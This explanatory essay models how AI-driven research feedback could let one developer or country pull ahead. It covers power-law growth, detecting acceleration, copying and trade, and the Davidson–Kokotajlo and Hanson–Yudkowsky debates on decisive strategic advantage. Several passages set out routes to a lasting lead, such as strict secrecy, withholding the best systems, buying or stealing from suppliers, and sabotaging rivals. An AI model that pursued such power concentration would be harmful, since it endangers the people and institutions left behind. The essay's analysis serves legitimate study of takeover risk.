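All four models fit the two measured rates. By October 2026 their values ranged only from 1.9 to 2.9, within METR's range of uncertainty. A year later, the first model would still have Anthropic at its current pace, while the last would have reached infinity.

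The date in the last column is also very sensitive to the measured speed-up. In a power law, 1/g falls at a constant rate, and the singularity comes when it reaches zero. It fell from 1 to 0.53 in 15.5 months, so it would reach zero after about 17 more. The same calculation would put the singularity in July 2030 if progress had sped up only 1.3-fold, and in late November 2026 if it had sped up threefold. METR considered both speed-ups plausible, but the second date has already passed without a singularity.

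The power law also attributes the whole rise in g to capability, although some of it had other causes and some came from AI taking over tasks for the first time. That last gain happens only once, and growth can then slow if r is below 1. Data from the transition to automated research mostly measure how fast companies are adopting AI, but the long-run outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find once adoption is complete.

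METR looked for signs that the acceleration would soon reach a limit. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The finding is some reason to doubt the first column of the table, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the other three.

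### How much data an ideal observer needs

With the random-arrival model of Li and colleagues, one can calculate how long acceleration would take to detect under ideal conditions. If each idea multiplies capability by m, it also divides the average wait for the next idea by m^(p−1).

Imagine an observer who knows the date of every idea. To test for acceleration, the observer estimates how fast the logarithm of the arrival rate rises from one idea to the next. The true slope is

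δ = (p−1) ln m.

With N waits to work from, the best possible estimate of this slope has a standard error of about √(12/N³). Suppose the observer wants to detect real acceleration 80% of the time, and to raise a false alarm in only 5% of cases where growth is exponential. The slope then has to be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which requires

N ≈ (74/δ²)^(1/3).

If p = 1.39, as in the 17-month example, and each idea adds 10% to capability, then δ is 0.39 × 0.095, or about 0.037. The observer needs 38 ideas. By then capability has risen 37-fold, and on average 13 of the 17 months before the singularity have passed.

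The result depends heavily on the size of the ideas:

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Ideas needed | Rise in capability by then | Average time passed | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 170 | 5-fold | 8 months | 9 months |
| 1.1 | 38 | 37-fold | 13 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000-fold | 18 months | 1 month |

Large ideas are easier to count, but each one uses up more of the remaining time, and their irregular arrival hides the trend. (The approximation is rough when there are only ten ideas.) A weaker feedback loop is harder to detect but leaves more time to detect it. If p = 1.1 and each idea raises capability by 10%, the observer needs about 93 ideas to detect the loop. By then, capability has risen about 7,000-fold and about 60% of the time to the singularity has passed.

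Real observers have much less information because they see only the scores of finished models, not individual ideas. Each model combines many ideas, and its timing depends on when a company decides to train it. One developer's releases may provide fewer than ten useful data points a year, and the benchmarks add noise. Real ideas also differ in size, so a run of large ones can look like ideas arriving faster.

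The ideal observer also knows that only capability can change the arrival rate. At a real company, hiring, new computers or a new training method can change it too. The same test might well have given a positive result for the acceleration of 2024, although AI was contributing little to research at the time. Distinguishing feedback from other causes of acceleration therefore requires records of staff, compute and AI use, of the kind that METR saw but mostly could not publish. An observer who picks the starting date of the acceleration after looking at the scores will also raise false alarms more often than the intended 5% of the time.

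Outsiders also learn of each advance late. In the middle row of the table, the ideal observer has an average of four months left when the evidence becomes strong enough. Someone who learns of each idea only when a model containing it goes on sale, three months later, would have one month left.

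## A leading team and the world at different growth rates

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past. Whether a company also pulls away from everyone else depends on its rivals' growth rate as well as its own. The simplest model of a lead assumes that each side grows independently, with no spillover. Spillover is the progress that a follower gains from a leader's work through publication, trade, imitation, staff moves or theft.

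Let A₁ be the leader's capability, growing at the rate g₁, and A₂ the follower's, growing at g₂. The log gap x is the natural logarithm of A₁/A₂. It is zero when the two are level and rises by about 0.69 each time the ratio doubles. Since ln A₁ rises at the rate g₁ and ln A₂ at the rate g₂,

dx/dt = g₁ − g₂.

The lead widens for as long as the leader's growth rate is higher, whatever law produces the two rates.

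### Constant growth rates

If neither rate changes, the ratio equals its starting value multiplied by e^((g₁−g₂)t). With doubling times T₁ and T₂, the ratio doubles every T₁T₂/(T₂−T₁).

Suppose a team doubles its capability every four months and the rest of the world every five. The team grows 25% faster, but the ratio of its capability to the world's doubles only every 20 months. If the team starts at a thousandth of the world's level, it needs about ten of those doublings, or 200 months, to catch up. By then the world's capability has doubled 40 times, a trillionfold increase, which is about as much as Forethought thinks software could improve before reaching physical limits.

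The catch-up time grows only with the logarithm of the starting deficit, so a team that started at a millionth of the world's level instead of a thousandth would need 400 months instead of 200. The difference in growth rates matters much more. If the team doubled every month instead of every four, it would catch up from a thousandth in about 12 months.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, calculates how fast a single company would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world. The company has a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. Nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month. Davidson bets against this happening when AI can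 first do human work in general, because he expects capital to double about once a year at that stage, and the company would then need almost nine years. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

A lead can also be measured in time, as how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If both start with equal capability, and the leader's doubles every four months while the follower's doubles every five, then after 20 months the leader is twice as capable as the follower and five months ahead. After 40 months it is four times as capable and ten months ahead. When growth rates are constant but different, the lead in time therefore grows linearly while the ratio grows exponentially.

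### A head start under the same law

Suppose both sides follow the same law, dA/dt = kA^p, with the same k and p, but the leader is further along. The follower then reaches each level a fixed time τ after the leader did, whatever the value of p.

If the world trails the leading team by a fixed time τ, the log of the ratio of the leader's level to the world's equals the leader's total log growth over the last τ. The ratio therefore stays constant if the leader's growth rate is constant, shrinks towards 1 if the rate falls, and grows if it rises.

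If p = 0.5, a follower that starts at a level of 1 and initially grows 10% a year is two years behind a leader that starts at 1.21. The leader's percentage lead falls from 21% to 10% after 20 years and 3% after a century. The absolute difference still grows, from 0.21 to 0.41 and then 1.21, so a chart of the two levels would show the lines moving apart even as the percentage lead shrank.

When p is above 1, both sides have a singularity, and the leader's comes τ earlier. If the leader has time s left before its own,

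A₁/A₂ = (1 + τ/s)^(1/(p−1)).

In the 17-month example of Chan and colleagues, p = 1.39 and the singularity comes at around month 19. The table adds a follower whose singularity comes at month 20.

| Month | Leader's time left (months) | Leader's level (start = 1) | Leader's level divided by follower's | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 | 1.14 | 1 month |
| 9 | 10 | 5.2 | 1.28 | 1 month |
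| 14 | 5 | 31 | 1.6 | 1 month |
| 17 | 2 | 320 | 2.8 | 1 month |
| 18 | 1 | 1,900 | 5.9 | 1 month |
| 18.9 | 0.1 | 700,000 | 470 | 1 month |

For the first 14 months, the leader has less than twice the follower's capability. Nearly all the widening happens in the last few weeks, when capability doubles many times a month. An observer who saw a 28% lead at month 9 would have little sign of how large it would become, especially since the follower was also growing quickly. At month 18.9, the follower is about 1,500 times as capable as the leader was at the start.

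A rising growth rate is enough to widen the ratio between the two sides' capabilities, so the ratio can widen without a singularity. Under the law A log A, each period in which both sides square their capability also squares the ratio between them. A lead of 10% becomes 21%, then 46%, then 114%. In the earlier example of Ord's four phases, each pass round the loop triples capability, and the passes shorten from 12 months to a minimum of one. A team one month ahead would have a lead of about 10% during the first pass. Once passes took a month, it would have three times its rival's capability, and the ratio would stay at three for as long as growth remained exponential.

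A ceiling on capability eventually removes the lead. If capability in the table could not exceed a million times the leader's starting level, the leader would reach that ceiling between two and three days before month 19, with about 650 times the follower's capability. The follower would catch up a month later, when it reached the same ceiling. The leader would have had more than 100 times the follower's capability for about three weeks. The importance of that lead depends on what the leader could do in those three weeks that the follower could not later undo.

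Davidson describes one way to make a temporary lead permanent. If a country produced 90% of world output when technology reached its limits, others would then catch up, but it would keep any resources in space that it had claimed during its lead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so those resources could be worth far more than everything the country had before. He leaves open whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

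### Small differences in k and p

Competing teams are unlikely to have exactly the same k and p. If they share p but differ in k, the team with the higher current growth rate, kA^(p−1), reaches its singularity first, so a higher k can make up for lower capability, A. With p = 1.39, a team with twice the k gets there first unless its rival starts with more than 5.9 times its capability.

In the next table, the leader has a 5% advantage over the follower in one quantity at a time. The follower starts at a level of 1, has p = 1.39, and reaches a singularity after 20 months.

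| Leader's 5% advantage | Singularity comes earlier by | Ratio after 3 months | After 12 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.4 months | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.3 |
| k | 1 month | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| p | 3 months | 1.01 | 1.38 | 8.1 |

After three months, the head start gives the largest lead and the higher p gives the smallest. By the end of the first year, the order has reversed. A rival with a slightly higher p would therefore be hard to identify early on, even though it would be the most dangerous of the three.

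The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of p. The date depends on p − 1, and raising p by 5%, from 1.39 to 1.46, raises p − 1 by 18%. A 5% rise in p − 1 would move the date by one month, the same as a 5% rise in k. In practice k may matter more, because teams doing the same kind of research have similar difficulty finding ideas but can have very different numbers of computers. If λ is 1, a company with twice the computers can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles k and would halve the time to its singularity from 20 months to ten. The head start in the earlier table saved only one month.

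The exponent p matters most when it is above 1 for one side and below 1 for the other. The side with the higher exponent then reaches a singularity while the other's growth rate falls, so the ratio between them eventually exceeds any limit, whatever their starting levels. This could take centuries if the two values are 1.01 and 0.99.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson's essay applies the same reasoning to countries. Output in most countries has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. Davidson argues this would change if AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. Countries could then invest their output in creating more labour, which would produce more output. This feedback would make growth superexponential.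 He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

He illustrates the consequence with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y is a country's output and Y₀ its starting value. This is a power law with p = 2, so the growth rate is proportional to output and an economy eight times as large grows eight times as fast. When the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by only 13%, and the ratio has risen from 8 to 71. If countries neither traded nor learned from each other, the largest would end up producing nearly everything.

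In a footnote, Forethought gives an example with less extreme numbers. A country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much, or more than 99% of the two countries' combined output.

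The example is right only if output has already been doubling every two years for 14 years. Under the equation with p = 2, most of the recent growth would have been slower than that. If the larger country grows at 3% now, its growth first reaches a two-year doubling pace about three years before its singularity, when it has 87% of combined output. Its share reaches 99% two months before the singularity, when its output is growing fast enough to double in about six weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, so the argument still holds, but it requires either much faster growth than the footnote suggests or a long period at the two-year pace.

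A country must also compete with the rest of the world combined. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or group of allies must start with more than half of world output.

He thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or about 70% of the total. China's ratio is 1 to 4 and would become 8 to 4, or two thirds of the total. The precedent is weak because it is a single case, and because Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output for its share to rise eightfold. It doesn't show that an economy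 with a quarter of world output could also grow eightfold relative to the rest of the world.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical analogies that a country can gain a decisive advantage over others without growing explosively. A 100-fold gap in output takes about 200 years to cross if output doubles every 30 years, but less than seven if it doubles every year.

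### Coexistence, selection and permanent winners

Researchers on the origin of life had studied the same equations decades earlier to find out which kinds of self-copying molecule would survive when several competed for the same materials. In their models, the amount of each kind follows a power law, with the same p for every kind but a different k.

Models of replicating molecules usually keep the total amount fixed by removing every kind in proportion to its amount, so one kind can gain a larger share only at the expense of the others. This removal does not affect the ratio between two kinds. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) point out in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* that the ratio changes according to the difference between their growth rates. The same is true for two AI developers.

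The outcome depends on p. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, list the three cases:

- When p is below 1, every kind persists, an outcome that Szathmáry called "survival of everybody" in 1991.
- When p is exactly 1, the kind with the highest k displaces all the others, however rare it was at first.
- When p is above 1, the result is "survival of the common", because being abundant makes a kind grow faster.

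Many short strands of genetic material that copy themselves in the laboratory have p close to 0.5. A new copy tends to stick to the strand it came from, and neither can be copied again until they separate. As a kind becomes more common, more of its strands are stuck in pairs, which slows its growth. Karev and Koonin show that the shares of the different kinds settle in proportion to k^(1/(1−p)), whatever the starting amounts. With p = 0.5, a kind with twice the k ends up four times as common. For two AI developers with p below 1, a head start therefore fades, but a higher k leaves a lasting lead with a fixed ratio between them.

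The standard example of p above 1 is the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps to copy the next. Eigen and Schuster (1978) found in *The Hypercycle* that this arrangement could preserve genetic information that would otherwise be spread over several competing molecules. The simplest hypercycle grows with p = 2. Piñero and Solé (2018) report in *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* that such growth reaches a singularity after a time inversely proportional to the starting amount, so a kind that starts twice as common reaches it in half the time.

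This makes an early winner very hard to replace. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, call the effect once-for-ever selection and report that it could explain why life has a single genetic code and why its molecules have a particular handedness. On this account, even a better code might have had no chance once the first was established.

Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, calculate the starting share a newcomer needs to survive when there are two kinds and p = 2. A newcomer ten times as efficient as the established kind dies out unless it starts with more than one eleventh of the total. In their simulations of finite populations, chance could decide the outcome near this threshold.

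The incumbent is much less secure when p is closer to 1. To overtake it, a newcomer must start with more than (k₁/k₂)^(1/(p−1)) times the incumbent's amount, where k₁ is the incumbent's k and k₂ is the newcomer's. A newcomer with ten times the incumbent's k needs a tenth of the incumbent's starting amount at p = 2, but only about 1/370 of it at p = 1.39. An early leader in AI could therefore still lose to a rival with far more computers, even if p is above 1.

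Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) later corrected the result for p below 1 in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*. They trace "survival of everybody" to a flaw in the simple equation, which makes a kind's growth rate approach infinity as its amount approaches zero, so nothing can die out. They instead modelled how strands pair up and separate. When a kind is rare, its strands seldom meet, so it grows exponentially. This limits how many kinds can coexist. If one kind never forms new pairs, it always grows exponentially and absorbs any increase in the total amount. It can then become far more common than the others even if it copies itself more slowly.

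A model of AI developers with p below 1 has the same flaw. The equation gives a tiny project an enormous growth rate, but such a project may lack the computers or staff to grow at all. The prediction that followers catch up is therefore more reliable for close rivals than for teams starting from almost nothing.

The comparison with molecules is also limited. In most of these models the total is fixed, so a kind of molecule whose share shrinks also becomes rarer and may disappear. An AI developer, however, can fall further behind while its own capability keeps rising. The comparison would be closer if the developer had to compete with the leader for a limited supply of chips, customers or investment.

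### What the assumption of no spillover hides

When both sides follow the same law, the follower's lag in time stays constant because the follower has to make every discovery itself, at the leader's pace. If it could copy some of those discoveries, it would move through the same levels faster than the leader did, and the lag would shrink.

The assumption also means that the leader can't use anyone else's work. Suppose that, in the first example, four fifths of the team's growth came from ideas published by the rest of the world. On its own, the team would double its capability every 20 months instead of every four. The world's capability would still double every five months, so the team would fall behind instead of catching up. A model that assumes no sharing therefore can't simply use growth rates measured while ideas were being shared.

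The assumption that nobody else adopts the leader's faster methods is less realistic the longer it has to hold. For the team that starts at a thousandth of the world's level, it has to hold for nearly 17 years. In the accelerating example, it has to hold for only 19 months, and most of the leader's advantage appears in the last month.

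## How copying and trade limit a lead

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked why the country that knows the most doesn't pull steadily away from the others, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Very large gaps did open where knowledge hardly travelled, as between Europe and the Americas before Columbus. The modest gaps between trading nations are therefore weak evidence about an AI developer that keeps its discoveries to itself.

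### Hanson's case for shared growth

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI project could grow in isolation. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that builds tools for improving its own tools. It sells almost nothing until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

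The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became dominant. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

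Engelbart is only one case, and his better tools didn't give him more staff. An AI developer with millions of AI researchers might supply much of that community itself, although these researchers would lack the variety of outside users.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gap. Leaks, shared standards and competitors' dependence on one another's inputs narrow it. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

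Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought this and the advantage that past wins give in later rounds explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. He then distinguished three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody dominates, even if competitors share nothing.
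- Progress is steeper, so one competitor dominates if they keep their discoveries secret, but not if they share them.
- Progress contains cliffs, so a competitor can share everything until it makes one more discovery, and then take over.

Yudkowsky put AI in the third group. Hanson replied that people can turn any large technology into a winner-takes-all contest by expecting one and refusing to cooperate. Yudkowsky thought such expectations could decide the outcome only in the second case. Hanson wanted a separate argument for why AI should be steeper than every earlier technology.

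### A lead with spillover

A small change to the equation for the log gap x shows what copying can do. It is only an illustration, since its copying rate is an assumption. Let s be the rate at which the follower closes the log gap by copying. At s = 0.1 a month, copying alone would halve the log gap in about seven months. If each side's own research gives it a constant growth rate, and Δg is the difference between those rates, then

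dx/dt = Δg − sx.

The leader's faster research widens the gap, x, at a constant rate, Δg. Copying closes a fraction s of the gap per unit of time, so it has a larger effect as the gap grows. The two effects balance when x = Δg/s.

The team described earlier doubles its capability every four months, while the world doubles its capability every five. With a copying rate of s = 0.1 a month, the ratio of the team's capability to the world's levels off at about 1.4. The table shows the ratio for other copying rates.

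| Copying rate s (per month) | Leader's final level divided by follower's | Follower's final lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 | 20 months |
| 0.02 | 5.7 | 10 months |
| 0.05 | 2 | 4 months |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2 months |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 month |

Even slow copying keeps a constant difference in growth rates from producing an unlimited lead. Once the ratio between leader and follower has settled, the follower doubles every four months, as the leader does, because copying makes up for its slower research. Two developers with equal growth rates may therefore differ considerably in research ability. If the leader prevented all copying, the follower would return to doubling every five months and the gap would start growing again.

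### Copying when growth accelerates

Under the power law, a small lead also raises the leader's growth rate relative to the follower's. If both sides have the same k and p, the difference between their growth rates is about (p−1)gx when x is small. The equation becomes

dx/dt ≈ [(p−1)g − s]x.

Copying narrows a small gap only while s is greater than (p−1)g. The time left before the singularity is 1/((p−1)g), so this is the same as requiring 1/s to be shorter than the time left. At s = 0.1 a month, 1/s is ten months, so the gap starts to widen ten months before the singularity.

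The next table uses p = 1.39 and a starting growth rate that would double capability every 4.5 months. These values put the singularity about 17 months away. The leader starts 10% ahead. The copying rate is a constant 0.1 a month in the third column. In the fourth, it starts at 0.1 a month and rises in proportion to the leader's growth rate.

| Month | Ratio with no copying | Ratio with constant copying | Ratio with copying that speeds up |
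|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

Copying at a constant rate delays the widening of the lead by several months but can't prevent it, because g eventually exceeds any fixed limit. An observer at month 6 would see a shrinking lead and might wrongly conclude that the follower was catching up for good. Copying that speeds up with research can keep the gap closed throughout. To do this with p = 1.39, it has to remove at least 24% of the log gap in the time capability takes to double.

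Yudkowsky's three cases roughly match conditions in this equation. If p is 1 or less, a head start doesn't widen even at s = 0. If p is above 1, the outcome depends on whether competitors share enough to keep s above (p−1)g. A cliff is a jump in g so large that no realistic amount of sharing could offset it.

### Whether copying would speed up too

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about which of the last two columns is more accurate. In his essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson calls copying the objection that leaves him most uncertain. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technologies. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a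 graph of how performance rose with computing time. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can obtain.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, leaks and successful spying would not increase by the same factor, because they would still depend on people in ordinary companies and governments. Responding to Davidson's essay in 2025, he also predicted that secrecy would tighten. He reasoned that once AI does the research, no human employee needs to know the important secrets, and a human spy can't join a workforce of AI systems in a data centre. If a leader advances at 100 times the human pace and a rival's engineers take a year to understand one of its products, the leader makes progress in that year that would take a century at the human pace.

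Davidson replied that AI would also speed up copying. Goods would reach other countries sooner, and a copier starts with clues that the inventor lacked, so there is no obvious reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. He also expected most copying to come from products and publications, so better protection against spies would not stop most of it.

The two were partly imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind people without advanced AI, and Davidson was thinking of countries using AI about six months behind the best. Kokotajlo accepted that countries with equally good AI could copy almost as fast as the leader invented. Davidson accepted that in a very fast explosion, a six-month lag might mean a millionfold difference in effective computing power, making copying too slow. He still thought followers might catch up after the software explosion ended, if building factories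 and robots took many more years.

Davidson and Kokotajlo could both be right, under different conditions. Suppose the copying rate in the illustration instead rises with the follower's growth rate, because the follower's own AI does the copying. With the same numbers as before, the follower catches up if the leader has less than about 11 times its capability. Beyond that ratio, the leader's growth rate is more than 2.5 times the follower's, and the follower's AI can't copy fast enough to catch up. Equal access to AI would favour Davidson's view, while a large initial gap would favour Kokotajlo's. The figure of 11 depends entirely on the assumed copying rate.

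### Trading blocs and small traders

Trade limits a lead even without copying, which is why Davidson requires a country to start with more than half of world output. A country with a quarter would be in a weak position to bargain its way above half, since it would fall behind if the talks failed. Davidson thinks a deal that keeps everyone's share constant is more natural.

A group of countries could pass the threshold more easily. Forethought puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so whether the group already has a majority depends on rounding, and it would lose that majority if any member left.

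A small economy can use trade to grow much faster than the rest of the world, but only while it is small. Suppose it produces 1 unit a year and the rest of the world produces 100, and each year, trade raises the annual output of both by 1 unit. The small economy doubles its output in the first year, while the rest of the world grows by 1%. By the time the small economy produces 100 units, the rest of the world produces 199, and they are growing by 1% and about 0.5% a year, respectively. The gap stays at 99 units, so equally shared gains can bring the small economy close to the rest of the world's output in relative terms, but not past it.

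A leader with a monopoly on the best AI could demand more than an equal share of the gains from trade. Davidson gives the example of American AI instructing workers in German factories to build improved robots. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could help build the next generation. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most of the new physical technology to be outside it too.

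### A leader that withholds its best systems

Kokotajlo thinks a leader could trade without giving up its advantage. It would keep its best AI for itself, sell older systems, and spend the income on raw materials and machines. In the simplest version, everyone else can buy AI that is six months old. This stops them from falling more than six months behind, but the ratio of the leader's capability to theirs still grows if progress speeds up. The leader is 2.8 times as capable as its customers if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

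The leader would still need things that others own. Davidson's main examples are ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the best chips. If a rival's AI is only six months behind, ASML can refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait for the rival. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy ASML, hire its staff, steal its data or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson doubts that theft would work, since companies like these store important knowledge on computers without internet connections and in their employees' heads. He also expects rebuilding their factories to take many months, even with much better AI.

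ASML's bargaining power depends on having a second buyer. This is why Davidson found Kokotajlo's case strongest if the leader could use sabotage to keep everyone else from developing comparable AI for years.

Cutting off trade altogether would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and its recovery time would depend on its growth rate. An economy that doubles every 30 years would need almost 48 years to recover, while one that doubles every week would need 11 days. Davidson therefore thinks a leader might accept the loss, or separate its economy gradually so that its output never falls. An 11-day recovery depends on growth continuing at the same pace without foreign parts, which a country that had to reinvent ASML's machines might not manage.

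Coordination seems a harder problem for the leading country. An American company profits from selling a robot abroad, but the sale also teaches foreign engineers how to build robots. The company has little reason to consider the harm to the country's lead, so the government would have to block many profitable sales and accept lower national income. Banning exports of AI services could also send customers to Chinese companies. Davidson thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group that has seized power in a coup, or from allies that extend today's export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian states behind. A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that weakened its position.

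Allies might also fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology might hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away. This fear is a real obstacle for a loose alliance but only a minor one for a country.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

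Kokotajlo's 2019 essay addressed people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Many of them thought that gradual progress, spread over many projects, would prevent a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo estimated a more than 30% chance that one project would have such a lead, even with gradual progress.

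He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily defeat those built 30 years earlier. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years before. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years. If it became 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

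Critics objected that such a lead would require one project to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world produces far more in total. If having more ideas speeds up research, that project's advantage grows.

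He also argued that an AI project could keep secrets for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it would have had to seal off a whole economy for decades, which is harder than sealing off one company. An AI company with rich backers could also go for years without selling its best work. In his scenario, a leader starts one year ahead, loses half of that lead to leaks and sales, and still has a reasonable chance of being able to take over.

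In the scenario, Kokotajlo mistakenly equated the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers of 10 to 100 give 5 to 50 years. For six months to equal 30 years, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake, explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader gets most of its ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars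 equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

Suppose public research produces 90 ideas a year and the leader adds 10 that it keeps secret. After three years the leader is 30 ideas ahead, and a rival using only public research needs four months to gain that many. If all research then becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs only 12 days to gain 30 ideas. After a year at the faster rate, the leader is 130 ideas ahead, but the rival is less than eight weeks behind.

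Kokotajlo had also assumed that the lead needed for a takeover shrinks as progress speeds up. In the example, 30 years of the rival's progress at the old pace is 2,700 ideas. A leader that keeps 100 ideas secret each year would need about 27 years to accumulate that many. If progress were 100 times as fast as at first, it would need less than three years. A higher share of secret research would also help. Kokotajlo suggested that having 30% of the strategically relevant research in one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. With that share and progress ten times as fast, the leader in this example would need about seven years.

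He withdrew the main argument but not the conclusion that gradual progress could lead to a decisive advantage. In his revised view, faster progress makes a lasting lead less likely, and this effect grows as research is spread over more projects. He still thought a takeover was probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as AI research.

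The same distinction applies to leads between present-day AI models. When progress is speeding up, the lag in months can shrink without the ratio falling. Release dates can also understate the lead of a company that keeps its newest models for internal use, as Anthropic did during METR's assessment.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Economic feedback could widen a lead even if discoveries spread. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs competing after AI can do all human work. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening its lead faster than the follower can respond. The term describes how the competition is developing rather than the size of the lead, so it can apply to a small lead that reinforces itself but not to a large one that is shrinking.

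The model tracks four log gaps between the leader and the follower: technology (x), deployment of AI in the economy (z), hardware (h) and income (y). The leader gets a temporary head start in the first three. After it fades, and while hardware is plentiful, the core of the model in simplified notation is

dx/dt = −sx + uz and dz/dt = vx − wz.

Here s is again the rate at which the technology gap closes, and w is the rate at which the deployment gap closes. The term uz represents what the leader learns from using AI more widely, and vx represents the extra deployment that better technology makes possible. With w positive, as Sytsma assumes, both gaps shrink if

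sw > uv.

The lead grows if the product of the two effects that reinforce each other, u and v, is larger than the product of the two closing rates, s and w. For example, if s is 0.15 a year and w is 0.2, their product is 0.03. The gaps then close if u and v are both 0.1. If both are 0.2, the gaps widen even though the follower keeps copying technology, but they widen very slowly, and the log gaps take about 26 years to double. Sytsma calls the loop between the two effects a flywheel.

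Scarce hardware limits deployment, but it can also protect a lead. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more. Let m be the effect of the income gap on hardware growth and d the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. If investment adjusts quickly, this loop widens the lead when

um > s(d − m).

Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap. When hardware is plentiful, it does not change whether the gap widens.

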